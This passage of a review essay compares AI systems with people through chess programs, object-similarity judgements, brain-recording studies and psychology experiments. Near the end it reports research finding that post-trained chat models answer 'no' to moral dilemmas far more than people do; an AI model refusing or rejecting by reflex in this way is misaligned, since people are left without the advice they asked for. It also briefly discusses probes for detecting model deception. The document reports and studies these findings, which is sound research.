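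The new concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that broke the usual human principles. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero, which trained without human games, lacks the fixed expectations people develop about which ideas matter in which positions. If so, AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it applies an idea, and the grandmasters could follow the new concepts because they already knew the ideas being combined.

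### Human mistakes without human ignorance

The Maia networks, by contrast, play like humans, but their internal workings need not be human-like. A human beginner who leaves a queen undefended has usually failed to notice the threat. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether Maia-2 also fails to notice the threat when it imitates a beginner. They collected more than a million positions where it blundered at its lowest skill setting but found the best move at higher ones.

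Probes for 172 concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy varied little with the skill setting. Maia-2's internal activity therefore contained this information even when its moves did not reflect it. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns internal activity into moves, separately for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest band of skill settings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

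Two results suggest that the retrained layer used knowledge already in Maia-2 rather than learning to play chess during retraining. A layer trained only on activity from the highest skill setting still reached 80.0% in the lowest band. And a layer trained for one concept generally didn't help with others, as it would have if it had learned good chess in general. Maia-2 therefore encodes much of what a beginner misses, even though it reproduces the beginner's mistakes.

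*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) found that Maia-3 relied on deeper layers at higher skill settings. The paper compares this to the way human players plan further ahead as they improve. The comparison is loose, because a deeper layer does not necessarily look more moves ahead.

In chess and Go, much of the programs' resemblance to human players in mistakes and style comes from training on human data, but programs can also learn concepts that humans use without seeing human games. Both opposing predictions about language models are partly right.

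### Learning with fewer human examples

Language models may now be moving in AlphaZero's direction. David Silver, a leading developer of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI is leaving an "era of human data". They predict that new agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience, because in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge that can be extracted from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). By February 2026 Silver had left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, based on this idea.

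Go is an unusually favourable case for their argument because the rules determine who has won. Mathematics and programming offer similar checks, but advice to a grieving friend can only be judged by what people think of it. Human influence on AI may therefore fade first in technical work.

Most language models also resemble AlphaGo Master more than AlphaGo Zero, because their reinforcement learning starts from a network that human data have already shaped. Knowing how often Master's network predicted professional moves would help, but the table of prediction accuracies in the AlphaGo Zero paper omits that figure. The closest evidence from language models is Binz and colleagues' 2026 finding that post-training makes the models less human-like in psychology experiments.

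For alignment, the important question is which likenesses depend on human data. Shared concepts may well survive a change of training, because a system that works on the same problems still needs them, and researchers could keep using probes to find them. Human-like mistakes are less secure, so people who supervise an AI system may become worse at guessing where it will fail. (KataGo, though superhuman, has lost to opponents that played in ways no person normally would.)

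Concern for other people could probably also be lost in further training. A Go program needs some grasp of territory to win, but it doesn't need to care whether its opponent enjoys the game. Likewise, a model rewarded only for valid proofs gets no reward for being kind or honest to the person who asked for them. If a language model has such traits because it learned from human writing, further reinforcement learning on technical tasks does not in itself maintain them, and developers would have to train and test for them separately.

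## Shared concepts: judging which objects and words are alike

AlphaZero could arrive at a concept such as mobility because the rules of chess make it useful. No fixed rules determine everyday concepts such as food, tools and animals, and people could have grouped things differently. It is therefore less obvious that a language model would group them as people do.

### Picking the odd one out

Psychologists often study concepts with the odd-one-out task, in which a participant looks at three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object provides the context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a tomato and milk. If the third object is a table, people may pair the tomato with the milk because both are food. If it is wine, they may pair the milk with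 the wine instead.

Software can turn many such choices into a set of dimensions. It gives each object a list of numbers, **x**, none of them negative, and counts two objects as similar if they score highly on the same dimensions. The probability that people pair objects *i* and *j* and leave out *k* is then

*p* = exp(**x**ᵢ · **x**ⱼ) / [exp(**x**ᵢ · **x**ⱼ) + exp(**x**ᵢ · **x**ₖ) + exp(**x**ⱼ · **x**ₖ)].

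Suppose there are only two dimensions, "food" and "drink", and that tomato scores (1, 0), milk (1, 1), wine (0.5, 1.5) and table (0, 0). The formula then gives a 58% chance that people leave out the table in the first set, and a 63% chance that they leave out the tomato in the second. In practice, the software starts with random scores and adjusts them until the predictions fit the choices, while a penalty pushes most scores towards zero. The dimensions have no preset meanings, so researchers name each one afterwards from the objects that score highest on it.

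The main collection of human choices covers 1,854 objects, which form 1.06 billion possible sets of three. *THINGS-data* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) collected judgements on 4.7 million of these sets. The judgements yielded 66 dimensions that predict about 64% of new choices, close to the noise ceiling of about 68%, the limit set by disagreement among participants. Much of that disagreement reflects lasting differences between individuals, since people who saw the same set again soon afterwards gave the same answer 86% of the time.

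### The dimensions behind models' choices

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked two models the same 4.7 million questions. GPT-3.5, which handles only text, received the name and a short description of each object. Gemini Pro Vision, a multimodal model that takes both images and text, received the photographs. The researchers then extracted 66 dimensions from each model's choices.

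Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. Animals, food, vehicles and electronics appeared in all three sets of dimensions. The threshold is lenient, since at a correlation of 0.4 one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. But the dimensions came from separate sets of choices, and the procedure did not push them to match.

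People also sorted objects by colour and shape, with dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things. GPT-3.5 had no such dimensions. Gemini had some for shape but none for particular colours, even though it was given the photographs. Both models used narrower categories than people did. GPT-3.5, for example, separated frozen treats from hot drinks, and livestock from wild animals.

The absence of a colour dimension does not mean that GPT-3.5 lacked information about colour. A dictionary-style description of a fire engine need not mention that it is red, whereas people in the experiment could see the colour. Du and colleagues found that text models made choices closer to people's when given descriptions of the particular image, with details such as colour and texture. At least part of the difference therefore lies in which features a model uses when it isn't told what to compare.

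These dimensions summarise behaviour, and a model's internal activity may be organised differently. Du and colleagues compared the similarities implied by two open models' choices with those in the models' internal activity, and found a correlation of 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and only 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that internal representations from a text-only Llama model predicted people's choices about pictures, though not up to the noise ceiling.

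### Which models are most human-like, and training for likeness

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision differ in too many ways to show what makes a model's concepts human-like, so Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 open models. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more like a third, using 128 of the 1,854 objects. They turned each model's answers into a map with similar objects close together. They rotated and rescaled each map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then measured how much of the variation in the human map it explained.

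Training to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of how human-like a model was, followed by the width of the network's layers and the length of text it could process. Larger models were more human-like on average (*r* = 0.45), but size had no additional predictive value once the other properties were accounted for. Training on images did not predict greater similarity to humans. These findings are correlational, and few of the models were multimodal.

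Some developers had released versions of a model from several stages of post-training. In these, training on example answers and on preferred answers tended to increase likeness to humans, while reinforcement learning with automatic checks had less effect. This is the expected pattern if the likeness comes from human data, but the comparison covered only three model families.

More capable models did not always match people better. Several open models matched people better than GPT-5.4 did, despite scoring lower on a test of difficult reasoning. FastText, an older and far smaller system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the text it appears in, also did notably well. Much of how people judge which objects are alike can apparently be recovered from simple statistics about which words people use together.

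Developers can also train models directly to be more human-like. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (October 2026) did this with three multimodal Qwen3-VL models. For each set of three objects, they removed the 66 human dimensions one at a time to find the one that most affected the predicted choice. A language model then wrote an explanation based on that dimension. If the dimension was "metallic", for example, the explanation would describe why two of the objects belonged together as metal things. The researchers trained the Qwen models on these explanations and the human choices, mixed with general material about images.

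Agreement with people on new sets rose from 52–55% to 56–57%. This closed 29% of the gap to the noise ceiling for one model but only 6% for the largest, whose judgments had started closest to people's. Simply naming the relevant dimension in the prompt lowered agreement from 53% to 49% in the model tested this way.

The training produced only a small gain in human-likeness, and its effect on general ability was mixed. Scores on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, fell slightly, by 0.05 to 3.6 points, but scores on MMMU, which asks university-level questions about images, rose by 3 to 4 points. The general material included in the training may have contributed to either change.

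### Smell, movement and colour

People can see and handle the objects in these experiments, and text may be a poor substitute for doing so. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. Some ratings were for fairly abstract qualities, such as how exciting or pleasant a word is. Others were for how much one experiences a flower, for example, by smelling it or through movements of the torso.

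For each question, the researchers checked whether a model's ratings resembled a person's as closely as another person's did. The table shows how many cases they found with no shortfall.

| Type of question | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini combined |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract features (7 questions per model) | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses (6 questions per model) | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement (5 questions per model) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

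GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini also learned from images. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on the questions most closely related to vision, and Gemini's advantage over PaLM showed the same pattern, but more weakly. This suggests that training on images helps, although the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways. This finding need not conflict with Studdiford and colleagues' result, because a model can judge that two flowers are alike without knowing how strongly people associate flowers with smell.

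Xu and colleagues cite research in which people born blind understood and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do, so language can evidently teach a good deal about a sense that the learner lacks. But blind people have bodies and other senses, so they can connect what people say about a ripe tomato with how one feels and tastes, which a text-only model cannot do. Xu and colleagues also suggest that people seldom write about the movements involved in ordinary actions, which would explain why the models did worst on questions about them.

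This difference from people is real but hardly alien, because anyone would expect a mind that had only read about flowers to be vague about their smell.

### Compression and nuance

Every system of concepts ignores some differences. Calling both a robin and a penguin a "bird" saves effort but leaves out that only the robin flies. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) examines how people and more than 40 language models handle this trade-off, using 1,049 items in 34 categories that psychologists had studied in the 1970s.

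When the researchers grouped the items by their representations in each model, the groups matched human categories well above chance. The average score was about 0.55 using the best layer of each model, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A version of BERT, a small model from 2018, reached 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times its size.

The models did worse on typicality. People consider an orange a better example of a fruit than a squash, but how close an item was to its category in a model's representations correlated only weakly with people's ratings, below 0.2 for most models. These correlations come from the models' input layer, which represents each word before any context is processed, so they may understate how well a model would match people if asked directly which item is the better example.

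To measure compression, Shani and colleagues scored each way of grouping the items by

cost = complexity + β × distortion.

Complexity is the number of bits of information that knowing an item's group gives about which item it is. Eight items have a complexity of 1 bit when split into two groups of four, and 2 bits when split into four groups of two. Distortion is how widely the items in a group are spread around their average, and β sets how much weight distortion gets. Larger groups lower the complexity but usually raise the distortion, because they combine less similar items.

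The models' groups were more efficient than human categories by this measure. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress information aggressively, while people keep details that seem inefficient by the same measure but help them adapt to new situations. For instance, a squash is botanically a fruit, but it is more useful for a cook to remember that it belongs with the vegetables.

However, the comparison probably favours the models. Shani and colleagues formed the models' groups with k-means, which minimises this kind of spread, whereas people did not develop their categories to score well on the formula. The weak match on typicality is better evidence of a difference, because it compares the models with what people said.

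An earlier result suggests that a model's apparent concepts can also depend on the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compares three ways of estimating which concepts are alike: listing their features, picking from sets of three and rating pairs. For people, all three gave similar results. The model's feature lists accounted for 78% to 89% of the variation in the human estimates, but its ratings of pairs accounted for only 14% to 51%. Newer models may be more consistent, but matching people on one task does not show that a model has stable, human-like concepts.

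### One world or one human record?

Models might share concepts with people because they learned from human data, or because both have to deal with the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) favours the second kind of explanation. It proposes that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know objects only by their shadows. A photograph of a dog and the sentence "a dog is running" are like two shadows of one event, and a network that models either kind of data well has to capture some of the structure behind both.

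Huh and colleagues tested whether vision and language models treat the same things as alike, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. They found each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, then scored the fraction that appeared in both lists. If three out of ten matched, the score was 0.3. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, even with vision models that had never been trained on text. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks also resembled one another more.

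Huh and colleagues suggest that each new task leaves fewer representations that work for every task, and that larger networks are more likely to find a good one. Minsky similarly argued that different minds will reach the same ideas because there are few good ones. The human concepts found in AlphaZero also support this view.

Researchers dispute how much models converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score as more similar for purely statistical reasons, partly because researchers compare many layers. They corrected for this by measuring how much similarity remained when the items were randomly matched. According to *What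 Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared after this correction, but the trend towards shared neighbours remained. For example, models increasingly agree that a wolf is among the things closest to a dog, but not on how close it is.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in October, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, that the correction itself can remove the overall trend because of how it treats the best-matching layer. Overall convergence therefore remains an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a correlation between two networks does not establish that either represents the world. To establish that, one would have to know how each network uses the activity being compared.

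Even if the convergence were undisputed, human data could still be its cause. People took the photographs, chose what was worth photographing and wrote the captions, so the vision and language models both learned from a human selection of the world. Vision models trained with captions matched language models more closely than other vision models, which suggests that human language also contributes to the match. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that different senses carry different information (touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour), which may limit how far models can converge.

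*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies the hypothesis to human-likeness, arguing that if brains share the representation that models are approaching, larger and multimodal models should resemble brains more. Studdiford and colleagues' results give little support to the corresponding prediction for similarity judgements, since neither size nor training on images made a model more human-like once other properties were taken into account.

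Some shared concepts clearly reflect a human point of view. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. The larger models tended to treat years far from the present as more alike, much as people find it harder to tell large quantities apart. For most models, the best-fitting formula for two years *i* and *j* on the same side of 2025 was

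distance = |log |2025 − *i*| − log |2025 − *j*||.

By this formula, 1970 and 2020 are about 23 times as far apart as 1525 and 1575, although both pairs span 50 years. Nothing in the physical world makes recent decades longer. Li and colleagues also found an uneven arrangement of years in separate systems trained to represent text, which suggests that the models learned it from human writing. An extraterrestrial who knew Earth's history well would have no reason to space the years this way.

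### What shared concepts contribute to alignment

Shared concepts make it easier to tell a model what to do. Someone who asks a household robot to put dangerous things out of a child's reach can't list them all, and relies on the robot to group knives with bleach and matches. Models' judgments of typicality match people's only weakly, which suggests that misunderstandings are most likely over borderline cases such as grapes or plastic bags, which are dangerous only to some children or in some situations.

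Shared concepts also help researchers inspect a model. A probe for deception needs examples people have labelled as deceptive, and it works best if the model's representations group things roughly as people do. If a model has several narrow categories where people have one, as GPT-3.5 did with animals, a probe trained on one kind of deception may miss another.

But having a concept doesn't determine how a model will use it. A model needs a concept of harm to follow an instruction to avoid harm, and it would need the same concept to cause harm deliberately. Its choices in an odd-one-out task therefore cannot show whether it will avoid harm or cause it.

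## Predicting brain activity from language models

Similarity judgements compare people's answers with models'. Brain recordings let researchers also compare a model's internal activity with the brain activity of a person reading or hearing the same words. If human text determines what a model learns, the two kinds of activity should have a good deal in common.

### From a sentence to a score

Researchers record brain activity in two main ways. A functional MRI scanner tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. Blood oxygen changes a few seconds after nerve cells become active. Electrodes on the surface of the brain are much faster, but surgeons implant them only in patients who need them, usually for severe epilepsy.

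The researchers then feed the same text to a language model and record one layer's activity. Much of this research uses GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 48 layers, each representing a token as a list of 1,600 numbers. For every voxel or electrode, a regression finds the weighted sum of these numbers that best matches the recorded brain activity, as the chess probes did for concepts such as mobility.

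An experiment may include only a few hundred sentences, so 1,600 weights can fit the recordings perfectly, noise included. Most researchers therefore penalize large weights and test the regression on language that wasn't used to fit it. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, usually divided by the noise ceiling.

The regression can use whichever parts of the model's activity help predict brain activity and ignore the rest. A high score therefore shows that the model contains information related to the brain's activity, but not that the model and the brain organise that information in the same way.

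### The founding studies

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 models with three sets of recordings from the brain's language network. This network is a group of regions, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond strongly to language. GPT-2 XL predicted the recordings best overall.

| Recordings | People | Noise ceiling | GPT-2 XL's score |
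|---|---|---|---|
| Scans during short written passages | 10 | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
| Electrodes during separate written sentences | 5 | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| Scans during spoken stories | 5 | 0.20 | 32% |

A perfect score on the passages corresponds to a correlation of only 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the recordings.

Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to fit the brain better (*r* = 0.44), while skill at other language tasks, such as judging grammar, made no difference. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is also built for prediction. They also found that GPT-2 XL scored about 51% before training, when its parameters were still random, and suggested that its architecture contributes to the match.

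Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for prediction more directly in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*. Fifty people read the transcript of a 30-minute podcast and guessed each word before they saw it. They guessed correctly 28% of the time, and the words they found easy to guess were mostly those GPT-2 gave a high probability (*r* = 0.79). Nine patients with epilepsy, with 1,339 electrodes between them, then listened to the podcast. Their brain activity carried information about a word up to 800 milliseconds before they heard it.

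The most interesting cases are when GPT-2's top guess was wrong. After "our story begins deep in the", for example, GPT-2 favoured "ocean", but the next word was "rainforest". Before the patients heard such words, their brain activity reflected the wrong guess, and afterwards it reflected the actual word. This is much better evidence of prediction than a correlation across models.

Brain activity that seems to anticipate the next word isn't conclusive evidence of prediction, because a likely word is closely related to the words before it, and lingering activity from those words could look the same. The effect remained when Goldstein and colleagues removed information about the immediately preceding word, but earlier words could still contribute. They accept that brains and language models process words by different internal mechanisms, but think both predict the next word, register how unexpected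 it is when it arrives, and represent words in context.

Children learn to speak from far less language than most of these models are trained on. In 2024, Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues reported that models similar to GPT-2 still predicted brain activity well after training on roughly as much language as a child might encounter. Their evidence came from two models and the same brain recordings of people reading passages.

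### Predictors that know nothing about language

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Schrimpf's three datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* and found a problem with the recordings. The same team extended the work in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026).

Schrimpf and colleagues divided the sentences at random between fitting and testing, so sentences from one passage often appeared in both sets. But brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds later, partly for reasons unrelated to language. To show how much this matters, Hadidi and colleagues built a predictor that encoded only which passage a sentence came from and which sentences were close together, without any of the words. With random division, it did about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three datasets.

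When the team held out whole passages instead, the wordless predictor necessarily scored zero. GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero. Among models that take context into account, those better at next-word prediction no longer fitted the brain data significantly better. Hosseini and colleagues had also divided their data at random, so their result needs the same check.

The team then asked what the remaining fit consisted of. They measured how much of it simple properties could account for:

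share = 1 − (*R*² of both together − *R*² of the simple properties) / *R*² of the model,

where *R*² is the fraction of variation in the held-out recordings that a predictor explains. If a model explains 4% of the variation, simple properties explain 3.5% and both together explain 4.5%, the share is 75%.

For the passages, the simple properties were the sentence's position, its number of words and a list of numbers for each word that stays the same whatever the context. These accounted for more than 85% of what GPT-2 XL explained. For the separate sentences, word position accounted for more than 80%. For the stories, position and the rate of speech accounted for nearly everything GPT-2 XL explained, but it explained so little that the figure is unreliable. In Feghhi and colleagues' analysis of the passages, GPT-2 XL explained only 3.4% of the variation, and the simple properties explained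 3.2%. Adding GPT-2 XL to a fuller set of properties that also covered word senses and grammar raised the total from 3.5% to 3.8%.

Position and word count accounted for more than 98% of the untrained network's fit. Feghhi and colleagues explain how a network with random parameters can encode both. One step in its calculation tends to give each token's numbers a positive average, so the total for a sentence grows with the number of tokens. The network also adds a fixed set of numbers for each position in the text, which makes sentences in the same position look alike. Neither property gives much reason to call the architecture brain-like.

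The critique is less damaging to trained models. Fixed word lists are simple, but they come from human text, capture a good deal of meaning, and did well at predicting which objects people judge alike. A match at the level of single words is a real similarity, though a shallower one than understanding sentences in the same way. Position may also be more than a nuisance, since activity at many of the electrodes builds up over a sentence as the reader works out its meaning.

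### The defenders' replies

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, one of Goldstein's co-authors, reviewed an earlier version of the critique. In *Open reviews* (2025), he accepts that dividing the data at random undermines Schrimpf's main results, but argues that most laboratories had avoided this mistake. Hadidi and colleagues agree. Of the 28 studies they checked that used other recordings, only one had divided its data at random.

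Nastase also points out that Schrimpf's recordings came from few people, who mostly read short or artificial material. But the link between next-word prediction and fit to brain activity also appears in larger datasets. In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) found it in 102 people, using two hours of recordings from each. The recordings combined functional MRI with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields.

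In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024), Antonello and Huth argue that language models match brain activity because they contain rich features, not because the brain shares their goal of predicting words. To predict text well, a model has to represent topics, word senses and grammatical roles, which any system that understands language needs, whether or not it predicts anything. A better predictor would then match brain activity more closely even if the brain didn't predict words.

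Two later results favour this explanation. When whole passages were held out, GPT-2 XL's middle layers fitted brain activity best, rather than the last layers, which are closest to its prediction. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tested people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Models predicted brain activity in all three languages, but how surprising the words were did not explain why some layers fitted better than others.

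Other work supports a closer relationship. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports that the order of a model's layers corresponds to the timing of activity in Broca's area, a language region in the frontal lobe. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained models to stop resembling brain recordings while still predicting text. These models did worse on tests of linguistic ability than comparison models that kept the resemblance. The features that fit the brain therefore seem useful for language, as Antonello and Huth would also expect.

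None of this establishes that language models and brains share a mechanism. In Avitan and Golan's experiments with vision models, the best-fitting model was often not the one that had produced the data. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied a stricter series of tests, and no language model passed any of them. Jia also ran one of these tests with brain recordings in place of the model. The recordings passed in a dataset that compared repeated recording runs but not in one that compared different people, so some of the models' failures may reflect the recordings.

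The claim that the correlations depend on human data is easier to defend. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found them only in models trained on human language. Hadidi and colleagues found that the network's design mattered little. Recurrent networks, which pass a running summary from word to word, fit brain activity about as well as transformers, the design behind GPT. Both results are what we would expect if the data determine what models learn. The similarity between models and brains may be mostly in how they represent words.

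### How the fit changes with training and size

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) followed eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, through training on about 300 billion tokens. They tested 34 saved versions of each model against five sets of brain recordings, holding out entire stories or topics.

For the first 128 million tokens of training, the models predicted activity in the brain's language network about as well as untrained models did. The fit then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and levelled off or declined. Its rise closely matched the models' improvement at grammar. Their world knowledge and everyday reasoning developed later and kept improving after the fit had stopped rising.

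*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found a similar connection with grammar. As models learned the rules of a language, a difference emerged in how well they predicted activity in the brain's two hemispheres. In a model trained mainly on English, both this difference and the command of grammar emerged later for French and Chinese.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also used data on how long 180 people took to read each word of a set of stories. Early in training, the words a model predicted poorly tended to be the ones people read more slowly, and models that matched reading times better also matched brain activity better. Both relationships weakened as the models became better than people at predicting text. Further training on human writing thus made the models more capable without making their language processing more human-like.

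Findings conflict on whether larger language models match brain activity better. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) compared 23 models and found that larger models and post-trained models resembled brain activity more closely. But larger models also provide more features for the comparison, which could itself improve the fit. When AlKhamissi and colleagues took the same number of features from every model, size no longer reliably predicted the fit.

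Newer models have shown no clear advantage in predicting brain activity. Hadidi and colleagues included Llama 3.2, which is several years newer than GPT-2, and found that all the main types of model fitted the brain about equally well. They caution that small, noisy datasets may put large models at a disadvantage. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, so outside researchers cannot apply it to the most capable commercial systems.

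### Language processing and goals

The brain's language network is fairly specialized. It responds to sentences whether people hear or read them, but *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) notes that it does not respond when people work with numbers, understand actions or think about other people's beliefs. People with brain damage confined to this network can lose language and still do mathematics, reason and understand what others are thinking. Some neuroscientists dispute such a sharp division, according to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), but few would place a person's goals in the language network.

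A good fit with the language network, even a perfect one, is therefore very weak evidence of what a model will try to do. A fraudster and an honest adviser both use that network to understand the sentence "she keeps her savings in this account". What they do next depends on motives, self-control and concern for her, which involve other parts of the brain.

The brain responses that language models predict badly may be more relevant to alignment than the ones they predict well. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* examined such responses to stories and found two main themes: social and emotional intelligence, and physical common sense. Further training on those subjects improved GPT-2 XL's fit, so the gap came at least partly from missing knowledge, and current models know far more. To compare people and models on concern for others, researchers would need brain recordings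 from people who are deciding how to treat someone, not just following a story.

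## Psychology experiments run on language models

Researchers can compare the decisions of people and models directly by giving both the same psychology experiment. Many of these experiments reveal cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from logic or good judgement. Like other shared mistakes, a shared bias is better evidence that people and models think alike than a shared correct answer is.

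### Arguments with believable conclusions

Psychologists call the influence of subject matter on reasoning a content effect. For example, people often accept this invalid argument: all students read, and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays. If all the students in a village read but never write essays, while two retired teachers there do both, the premises are true and the conclusion is false. People are much less likely to accept the argument if "write essays" is changed to "are professors", even though its form is the same, probably because the odd conclusion makes them look for the flaw.

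Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new problems of this kind, which no model could have read before, and gave them to people and to five language models. Both tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, whether or not the argument was valid. The models also tended to get the same arguments right as people did, and they were less confident about the ones that people took longer to answer.

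The models resembled people less closely on the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, and learn the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. They choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. The right choice is D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but people tend to choose D and 3. A familiar rule, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol, makes the task easier for people, and it generally helped the models too. When the models were wrong, they made the typical human choice less often than people did and more often picked a card like the F, which cannot break the rule. The pattern of errors depended partly on how the researchers scored the models' answers.

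Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for content effects. A model may copy faulty inferences from the people who wrote its training text. Or it may learn that believable statements are usually true and rely on this because it helps predict text, much as people rely on it because it usually works. The second explanation would also apply to an extraterrestrial, which would presumably accept bad arguments for conclusions that are believable on its own planet. Determining which explanation is correct would require training models on altered text.

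### Errors that vanished as models improved

One human error, giving a tempting wrong answer, first became more common in OpenAI's models and then almost disappeared. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) asked people and ten models questions designed to prompt this error. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the task is to say when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59 because the colony doubles on the last day.

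| | Tempting wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
| GPT-3 (the last version tested) | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

The smallest models mostly gave answers that were wrong in other ways, so a model had to understand the question before it could fall for the trap. ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning, but this was not the only reason it succeeded, since the GPT-4 version was still right 88% of the time when told to answer without explanation. Showing the older GPT-3 seven solved examples raised its score on questions like the one about bats from 12% to 92%.

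*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* found that most of the wrong answers language models gave to classic reasoning problems did not come from the bias that misleads people. Some biases have lasted longer than others. According to *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did better than people on the Wason task in almost every condition, but their judgements of word frequency still showed signs of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

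### Moral advice that depends on the word "no"

Post-training can strengthen human biases and create new ones. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how four chat models and 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. Omission bias, the human tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action, was stronger in the models.

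Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call. On dilemmas adapted from Reddit, this bias averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the models.

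To find the source of both biases, the researchers compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The chat version had the biases but the base model did not, as Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The developers had apparently introduced them while trying to produce a well-behaved assistant.

A model that keeps answering "no" might be morally cautious, or it might favour the word itself. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these possibilities in ten newer models by independently varying the question, the order of the options and their labels. The largest bias, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.91, in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the position of the options. When the options were labelled A and B, the model had no measurable preference for rejecting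 a proposal. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased on yes-or-no questions, but with the other labels it showed a preference of 0.42 for the verdict that affirmed whatever the question proposed.

When the models instead stated their decisions in their own words, those decisions closely matched their ratings of each course of action (median correlation 0.87). The models therefore had fairly stable moral judgements, which the yes-or-no format distorted. Experience with people gives little reason to expect this distortion, since survey researchers worry about respondents who agree with everything. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models (2025)* found that models instead leaned towards "no", even where "no" meant agreeing.

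### Twenty-six million human responses

Studies of single biases give an uneven picture because their results depend on which biases researchers choose to test. Psych-201, a much broader dataset that Binz and colleagues released in 2026, contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments on memory, gambling, language, moral judgement and other subjects. The researchers measured the probability that models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families assigned to each participant's actual responses.

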